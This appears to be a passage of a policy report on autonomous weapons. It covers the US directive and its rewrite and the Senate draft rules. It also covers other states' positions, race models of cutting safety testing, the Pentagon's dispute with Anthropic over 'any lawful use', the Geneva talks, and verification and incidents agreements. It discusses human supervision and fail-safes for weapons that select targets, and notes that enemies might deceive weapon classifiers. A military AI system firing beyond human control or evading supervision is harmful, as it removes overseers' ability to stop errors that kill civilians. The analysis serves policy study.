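The Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine in April, Bloomberg reported. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western coverage, describes present rules under which people initiate actions and possible future systems in which AI would initiate them under human control. It adds that the pace of war and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. This is a second-hand account from an interested party, so its exact wording should not carry much weight.

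If the account is roughly right, the doctrine anticipates a large change. An AI that starts an action while a person watches is close to an operator-supervised weapon. Armed forces have accepted that arrangement for defending ships against missiles that are only a few kilometres away. In a bombing campaign under the same arrangement, supervisors would have to catch errors like the outdated entry for the school in Minab before the weapon arrived. However, doctrine alone does not authorise a weapon, and the directive would still apply.

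The White House memorandum of 5 June calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual review is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each administration a regular opportunity to weaken the rules.

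The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Commanders have good reason not to want a supplier switching off an air defence during a raid, but these provisions also remove one party that might have refused a use it thought unsafe.

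Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how a rapid rewrite would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that American forces depend on bases in other countries, and that a host government might expel them after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy could therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Nobody seems to have shown that an enemy is planning this, but deceiving a classifier might well take fewer resources than attacking the base.

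The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy may be secret. The January 2023 text remains the best available guide to the rules.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Planners were to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. A single command could write consistent rules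 for automatic fire, which would be better than each service writing its own. But its approved mission is to build and sustain these forces rapidly, so someone outside the command should probably judge whether they are ready.

### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would turn much of the directive into law. Even if the wording stayed the same, the Pentagon could no longer change those rules by itself. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision and later co-authored the automation-bias experiments, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in law.

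The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces that addition to Senator Mark Kelly. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires that human operators be able to supervise systems and to intervene or end an engagement. It also requires systems to have a fail-safe that allows manual control and to keep records of their target-selection data and logic.

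The record-keeping rule could be among the most useful, because investigators of the Minab strike would want the kind of log it requires. However, a learned classifier has little readable logic to record.

The supervision rule raises a harder problem for denial, because nobody can supervise a drone while it keeps searching for new targets after its link fails. If the rule applies throughout a mission, it would forbid the fail-deadly setting. If it applies only to the design, a drone whose radio works in good conditions would comply. Which reading applies may depend on a few words of the final text, or on how Pentagon lawyers interpret them.

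NOTUS reports that the bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. This would close a gap, since the directive covers only weapons and planning software such as Maven is arguably not a weapon. Another provision would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee otherwise largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

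The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. Congress was still working on the year's defence bill in early December, so it could yet change or drop any of these provisions.

### What other states declare and what they do

In its best-known statement, a 2018 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, China defined unacceptable weapons by five features. They had to be lethal, operate with no human involvement at any stage, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little. In a 2022 paper, China distinguished unacceptable systems from acceptable ones that stay under human control.

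Chinese warships carry automatic close-in guns much like the American ones, and China bought Israeli Harpy munitions in the 1990s. China's armed forces do not publish their firing rules, so outsiders have little basis for saying how much human approval a Chinese crew needs, and they should not infer it from the Geneva papers.

Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes, a position that would permit nearly any arrangement. The evidence of what Russia does in practice comes mainly from wreckage and from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. If investigators are right about the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia, human control there consisted of selecting a petrol station as the target in advance.

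The United Kingdom's 2022 policy statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits set beforehand, which makes the policy close to the American standard. British ministers have said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, which has an automatic mode, so the ministers' claim holds only if "fully autonomous" means something more independent than Phalanx in that mode.

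Britain has sometimes had people choose targets even when a weapon could find them on its own. The original Brimstone missile could search an area for armoured vehicles with its own radar. For Afghanistan, where soldiers, insurgents and civilians used the same roads, the Royal Air Force added laser guidance so that a person could pick the vehicle.

Israel has said at the Geneva talks that existing law is enough and that human judgement will always be part of the process. It fields more automatic weapons than most states. Besides the Harpy, it has Trophy, a system on its tanks that fires automatically at incoming rockets, which may arrive within a second. Automation is easy to justify for Trophy but harder to justify for Lavender, whose use is disputed.

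These declarations would do little to help one navy predict another's behaviour. All five states can truthfully say that people are in charge, because each decides what that means. All five also have weapons that fire at incoming missiles without human approval. Their policies could differ more on drones that search for vehicles or ships, where the declarations are vaguest and the practice is mostly secret.

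### Whether "appropriate" binds anyone

Defenders of the American standard argue that no single rule could fit a ship's gun, a loitering munition and a drone patrol. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that called the wording deliberately vague, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the setting. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make the ship's gun too slow to stop a fast missile, but a rule loose enough for the gun would be reckless for a drone over a town.

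They also point to the senior review, which CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes as "incredibly rigorous". The paper also notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Even a Pentagon official got this wrong in June, telling NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had "always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require that.

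Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies but calls it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Critics of the wording ask what a commander would have to do to violate the directive. Suppose the frigate's captain leaves automatic fire on for four hours after the air routes reopen because he expects another raid. Officers could disagree about whether this was a judgement appropriate to the threat or negligence. The captain, who is tired and fears for his crew, will find it easy to accept that his judgement was appropriate.

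The directive's defenders can reasonably answer that this question was always meant for the rules of engagement, and the frigate's orders were precise about height, speed, direction and time. But the same chain of command writes those orders, keeps them secret and can loosen them in minutes. Critics want a limit that holds even when the chain of command wants to loosen it.

A rule can set numerical limits when it covers one kind of weapon. The 1996 landmine protocol specifies failure rates and deadlines in days because everyone involved was discussing the same sort of mine. A navy could do the same for automatic guns, for example by requiring a senior officer to renew automatic mode every two hours. The argument for flexibility justifies a general standard, but it is a much weaker reason for having no published limits on particular weapons, except where an enemy could exploit those limits.

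The available evidence does not show how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. But the Pentagon could publish the number of weapons that officials have rejected or sent back for more testing without naming them, and several such cases would strongly support CSIS's description. The closest public evidence is an October report by a congressional watchdog, covered in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), in which officials said that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the senior reviews, though the directive requires weapons to comply with the Pentagon's AI principles.

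Incentives also affect how officials read a flexible standard. Vincent reports that in a memo dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a central task force. Drones fly over American bases, and slow approvals leave those bases exposed, so it makes sense to record delays. The memo also keeps legal reviews in place. But if an official holds up 50 requests and one of those delays prevents a gun from firing at a medical helicopter, the task force will receive 50 reports of risk, none of which will mention the helicopter.

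## How military competition changes the balance between speed and control

Hegseth wants faster approvals because he expects enemy drones to keep improving while American officials deliberate. Chinese and Russian officials can make the same argument about American weapons. If all three governments act on it, each may cut its testing short and end up with less reliable weapons and no lead. Formal models of such races mostly support this worry, but under some conditions in these models, a government gains by testing properly whatever its rivals do.

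### Two models of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

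A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They will all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when se/μ equals 1/n, which gives

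s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 therefore settle at s = ½, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the figure is 80 per cent. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
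|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the safest condition is the one in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. When there is less enmity, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because more leaders discover that they are far enough ahead to take precautions.

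In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They study two states, A and B, racing for a dangerous military technology, and A wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If A leads by 0.2, it wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. A decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large improvement in the odds.

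In this model, states that discover a wide gap between their capabilities feel less pressure to cut safety, while states that discover a narrow gap cut it drastically. In the worked example, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. But it still built more than 1,000 by 1965, although their model predicts that a state so far ahead would ease off. The example supports the claim that fear of falling behind can start a race, but is much weaker evidence that better information ends one.

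Denial weapons fit these models loosely. Neither side wins a counter-drone race permanently, because each counters the other's new designs within months. A small lead therefore probably matters less than it would have in the race for the first atomic bomb, though it would matter more if one side had already chosen a date to invade.

Both models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but rival drone fleets may patrol the same strait, and either could cause one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both states cut safety further. This is because each state still bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, a lower chance of winning, but now controls only part of the risk.

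### When shortened testing stops paying

A simpler game shows what could reverse the result. Suppose A and B each choose between full and shortened testing for a new drone fleet. A side gains 3 points if it fields first, loses 6 if it fields second, and gets 0 if both field at the same time. The loss is larger than the gain because the side that is behind may be attacked. A side that shortens its testing also loses c points from its own extra accidents, such as friendly aircraft shot down and drones that fail in battle. These figures are illustrative.

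With c = 2, the results are as follows, with A's points first:

| | B tests in full | B shortens |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| **A shortens** | 1, −6 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A does better by shortening its testing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with −2, although each would have had 0 if both had tested in full.

Now change only c:

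| Cost of own accidents | A's gain from shortening if B tests in full | A's gain from shortening if B shortens | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +4 | Shorten |
| 4 | −1 | +2 | Do whatever B does |
| 7 | −4 | −1 | Test in full |

Shortening is always the better choice when c is below 3 and never when c is above 6. Between those values, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. At c = 4, A should shorten if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do so, which means that suspicion alone can start a race that neither side wants.

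People seem to respond to c, the maximum risk to themselves, roughly as the game predicts. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option less often when this risk was high. An accompanying evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, favours always choosing the unsafe option when the risk is low and being conditionally safe when it is high. But some participants kept cutting safety even at considerable risk to themselves, because they were also responding to what their rivals did.

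The result of competition depends on who suffers from an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which failure harms every player, and finds that they keep racing however large the catastrophe is. One explanation is that a player who holds back is still exposed if the rival goes ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

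When a denial weapon shoots down its owner's aircraft, the owner bears a loss that longer testing could have prevented, so it has a reason to be cautious. But if a mistaken shot starts a war, other countries share the harm. A government that doesn't count harm to foreign civilians will also set c too low. If the true harm is 5 points and 3 of them fall on foreigners, that government will act as though c were 2.

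Officials also learn c largely from the testing they are considering shortening. A programme that skips trials in jamming and bad weather will have no recorded failures in those conditions, so its system may look as if it never needed the trials.

### Replicator and the Taiwan Strait

Replicator is the clearest American example of military buying in response to a rival. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". The drones would delay an invasion fleet for about a month while other forces arrived.

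By the August 2025 deadline, the military had reportedly received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, took over the work.

Although Replicator is good evidence of faster buying, it does little to show that safeguards weakened. It used existing budgets and shortened procedures to choose products, but it created no exemption from the directive on autonomous weapons. One of its first purchases was the Switchblade 600, whose operator picks the target. Conditions in the strait may put more pressure on the rules later, because an operator can't pick targets for thousands of jammed drones. A commander would then want drones that search for ships on their own, and those need the senior reviews.

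### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. This speeds up buying a little, since lawyers no longer have to negotiate each company's exceptions. It also removes contractual limits, a safeguard that commanders could not waive by themselves. The laws of war and the directive (which the White House has since told the Pentagon to rewrite) still apply. But no law sets a maximum error rate for target recognition, so a use can be lawful and still rely on software that isn't ready.

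Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, wanted to keep two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the following timeline, taken from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

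Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that present frontier models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable and that the department had not accepted. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, replied by accusing Amodei of wanting personal control of the US military.

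Michael's complaint deserves serious consideration because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive and a crew under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. So does Amodei's argument, because a model's makers have usually seen it fail in ways its buyers have not. Anthropic also has its own interests to protect, since an accident with a weapon running on Claude would damage its reputation. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the Pentagon could have kept the final decision about use and still accepted the offer of joint research.

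A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on 25 September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The vote was 2–1, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) adds that a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August. The appeals court applied a procurement law and did not decide whether any model is reliable enough for a weapon.

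This dispute has little to do with faster buying. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Claude as extensively deployed in the department for work such as intelligence analysis, so removing it probably slowed that work. The larger effect may be on other suppliers, which now have reason to fear that if they warn the Pentagon that a product is unready for some use, they will lose the rest of their business. Officials will then find it harder to learn the true value of c.

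### Counter-drone approvals and a new command

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes a memo of 28 September that aims to speed up counter-drone efforts in several ways. A single task force will keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for every counter-drone weapon review. This saves time without lowering the standard, because an engineer at one base can reuse what an engineer at another has already established, such as where a gun's missed rounds fall.

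The memo also orders a single process for "authority to operate", the security approval that lets software run on military networks. Approval should take days or weeks instead of months, but only for "tested, validated systems", so the testing requirement remains. The value of that requirement depends on who does the testing and under what conditions, and the Pentagon's independent test office now has fewer staff.

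Under a third provision, reviewers must treat any delay as an operational risk, which can weaken a safeguard without changing any rule. The "risk of inaction" records that Hegseth added in November add to the pressure against delay, and they would be fairer if they also listed the expected harm from approving. The November memo also changed the route for legal reviews. Vincent reports that completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force charged with removing delays. The reviews still take place, and the change may only have been a correction about which office exists.

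Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command two days after the September memo. His stated reason was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Planners had until 4 December to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics. They are to nominate a commander by 7 January and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

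Career fields could be among the more useful measures for control. A sailor who has spent six years with uncrewed boats is more likely to notice when one behaves strangely than a sailor on a two-year posting. Most of the command's approved mission, however, concerns speed, scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment with something cheaper. The mission doesn't mention testing, but it is only one sentence long, so the omission proves little. The Senate's draft defence bill would also give a similar command joint training and doctrine, both of which would help crews predict what their machines will do.

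These measures speed up procurement much more clearly than they loosen any rule on firing weapons. The safeguards they weaken mostly depend on people, such as suppliers and reviewers, being able to say no.

### China, Russia and wartime practice in Ukraine

American officials justify this haste mainly by pointing to China, whose programmes are largely secret. China's armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Foreign observers could see that the vehicles exist, but could learn almost nothing about how autonomous they are or how they were tested. Rivals therefore learn that the gap in equipment is narrow but not how large the gap in reliability is, a combination that leads to worse outcomes in the race models.

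Chinese officers appear to worry about the reliability of military AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read 59 Chinese-language journal articles by officers and defence scholars, and found concerns about scarce data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. The articles are evidence against the assumption that China will accept any level of error to get ahead, though officers may publish such worries and still field the weapons.

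Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In practice, Russia has put cheap commercial computers into expendable drones and apparently experimented with the drones over Ukrainian cities. When one hits a house, Ukrainians suffer nearly all the harm. This makes c close to zero for Russia, so the game predicts that Russia will shorten testing whatever Ukraine does.

Ukraine has stronger reasons to be careful because it fights mostly on its own land, among its own people. It has nevertheless shortened formal trials, and front-line units report faults to manufacturers, who may change the software within weeks. Units also earn points for hits they confirm on video and exchange them for equipment in an online market, so they soon stop choosing drones that keep missing.

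That is a kind of testing, and it probably works better than a peacetime trial for common faults, but it works less well for rare ones. If a weapon hits the wrong object once in a thousand uses and each unit uses it 50 times, 95 per cent of units will never see the error. Units also earn points for hits on the enemy, so they have less reason to examine a drone that went astray.

### Why armed forces have their own reasons to want control

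Critics of the race argument dispute that a military gains an advantage by giving up safety, because much of what makes a weapon safe also makes it effective. A drone that breaks off for no reason, collides with its neighbour or attacks a decoy has failed as a weapon. A commander who can't predict where his drones will go also can't safely send his own troops or aircraft near them, so he loses much of the drones' benefit.

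Crews have the most to lose when an automatic gun fires at the wrong target. The officer who switches it on is usually standing next to it, with friendly aircraft overhead, and if it fires at friendly forces once, the crew will probably leave it off for the rest of the war. Such mistakes also damage careers. When the USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, Navy investigators mainly blamed the ship's captain.

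Armed forces have cancelled or delayed weapons on these grounds even under heavy competitive pressure. In 1985, when Soviet attack helicopters were a real concern, US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger ended the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun programme after it had spent about $1.8 billion, because trials had convinced him that it wasn't worth more money. Officials kept the LOCAAS munition out of service because they thought it might hit the wrong vehicles. In the summer of 2025, during a Navy test off California, a software fault left one drone boat idling and another ran into it. Although the Navy wanted the boats for the Pacific, it stopped to find out what had gone wrong, and the Pentagon paused a contract with the company that supplied control software.

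Combat exposes poor equipment faster than any reviewer could. Several American-made small drones did badly in Ukraine because they were expensive and could not withstand jamming, so Ukrainian units bought Chinese commercial models instead.

Mistakes can also lose a military its access to allies' territory. In November 2011 NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts, in an attack that American investigators blamed largely on poor coordination. Pakistan shut NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for seven months and made the United States leave an airfield from which it had flown drones. The US defence secretary said at the time that the longer northern routes cost about $100 million more a month. People made those mistakes, but a host government is unlikely to be more forgiving if a machine makes them. In its letter, Senator Gallego's office (2026) mentions overflight rights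 as well as bases, and asks whether the Pentagon has told allies which autonomous weapons are on their territory or passing through it.

On this view, c is high for nearly every denial weapon, and a government benefits from testing fully whether or not its rival does the same. A state might even welcome its enemy rushing an unreliable fleet to sea.

The argument is strong where a failure is frequent, visible and harmful to the owner. The Sergeant York's faults appeared in trials, and the drone boats collided in front of witnesses. The argument is weaker for a fault that appears once in 10,000 encounters, or only when two hostile fleets meet, because neither trials nor daily use will reveal it in time. The Navy, for instance, spent heavily on Aegis corrections only after the Gettysburg had fired.

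Individual incentives may also differ from the institution's. A programme manager holds the job for perhaps three years and earns credit for fielding a system on time, while somebody else will answer for an accident in year six. The Sergeant York case depended on trials that people outside the programme could see, so the argument from military self-interest works best when a military keeps independent testers and listens to them.

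### The Geneva talks and the 2023 declaration

Rivals could also escape the race by agreeing to slow down together. The main forum for such talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March that the members were trying to agree on a non-binding text on lethal autonomous weapons. The chair of their expert group told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September.

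A review conference in November then had to decide what to do next. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail, from the point of view of someone who wanted a treaty. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

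JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia for relying on existing law. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

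A treaty based on the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposals would still allow most existing denial weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects can't be sufficiently predicted, and restricting the targets, area, duration and surroundings of the rest. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles could easily comply. The ban on unpredictable weapons would most directly affect systems that use machine learning, but states would have to agree on how to test for predictability, and a few dozen trials without a failure would be weak evidence of it.

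The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere without Russia and the United States, as other states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it, citing the threat from Russia. They wanted the mines for denial. A ban that binds only the states that choose to join can evidently last for decades, but it comes under most strain when a member expects an invasion.

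The United States prefers the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it pledge to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses, to train its users against automation bias, and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

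States that already think c is high lose nothing by signing such a text, and it may help their smaller allies write rules of their own. But the text does little to curb a race, because it gives no state new grounds for confidence in a rival. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States publicly agreed on one narrower point, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

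### Why rivals can't easily inspect software

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they cannot see whether a drone needs human approval before it fires, because two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting. Even if an inspector checked that setting, the owner could change it the next day. Few states would allow the inspection, because an enemy that obtained a copy of the drone's target classifier could use it to find a disguise that fools the drone.

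Cryptography solves part of the problem of verifying a drone's software. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the code. A state could deposit the hash of its approved software, and inspectors could compare it with the hash of a drone chosen at random. If the two matched, inspectors would know that the program was unaltered without seeing its contents. However, they would have to trust the drone's own computer to report the right file, and they still wouldn't know how the program behaves. A force that updates its software every month would also have to deposit a new hash each time.

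Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed in 2013 that states keep tamper-proof records of every engagement and let inspectors examine specific records after a disputed attack. The records could show whether a person had approved the attack, but only after it had happened.

Even imperfect inspections could be enough in some cases. In the game with c = 4, A tests in full as long as it puts the chance that B is cheating below one in three, so inspections that cut A's estimate from 50 per cent to 20 would lead it to test in full. With c = 2, even perfect inspections would not change A's choice unless cheating also carried a penalty, because A gains by shortening its tests even when it knows that B has not.

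Rivals could also make a pact like the one modeled in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact enforces itself if both sides would lose by breaking it. For denial weapons, the leader might share methods for building run-time monitors, which make a drone safer without making it much better at finding targets. The side that is behind would have to give up something the leader can observe, such as a particular type of vessel.

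### An incidents agreement

Rules about visible behaviour avoid most of the inspection problem. In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Captains could see whether the other side's ships were complying, so nobody had to inspect them. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

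CNAS proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement could set a minimum distance between patrols. The two drone patrols over the disputed strait started 6 kilometres apart, at the limit of their missiles' range, so one sensor error was enough to make A's drone fire at once. If an agreement had kept them 15 kilometres apart, the same error would have sent A's drone towards B's, and they would have needed 30 seconds to come within range even if both flew straight at each other. A supervisor who takes 25 seconds to intervene could have stopped A's drone before it fired. Each side can measure the distance by radar without knowing anything about the other's code.

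The agreement could also cover how states respond to incidents. Each state might promise not to fire on a crewed vessel in retaliation for losing a drone, and to use a hotline before sending more drones to the scene. Rivals cannot check such promises in advance, but every incident would provide some evidence of whether the other side keeps them.

China and the United States already accept a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, which 21 navies adopted in 2014 with crewed ships in mind. Extending the code to uncrewed vessels would be a smaller step than a new treaty. It would be less effective with a state that deliberately uses close encounters to wear down a neighbour or test its reactions, because that state wants the other side to be nervous. The rules would also lapse once a war began, but they could prevent an accident from starting one, and avoiding an accidental war is the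 goal both governments are most likely to share.
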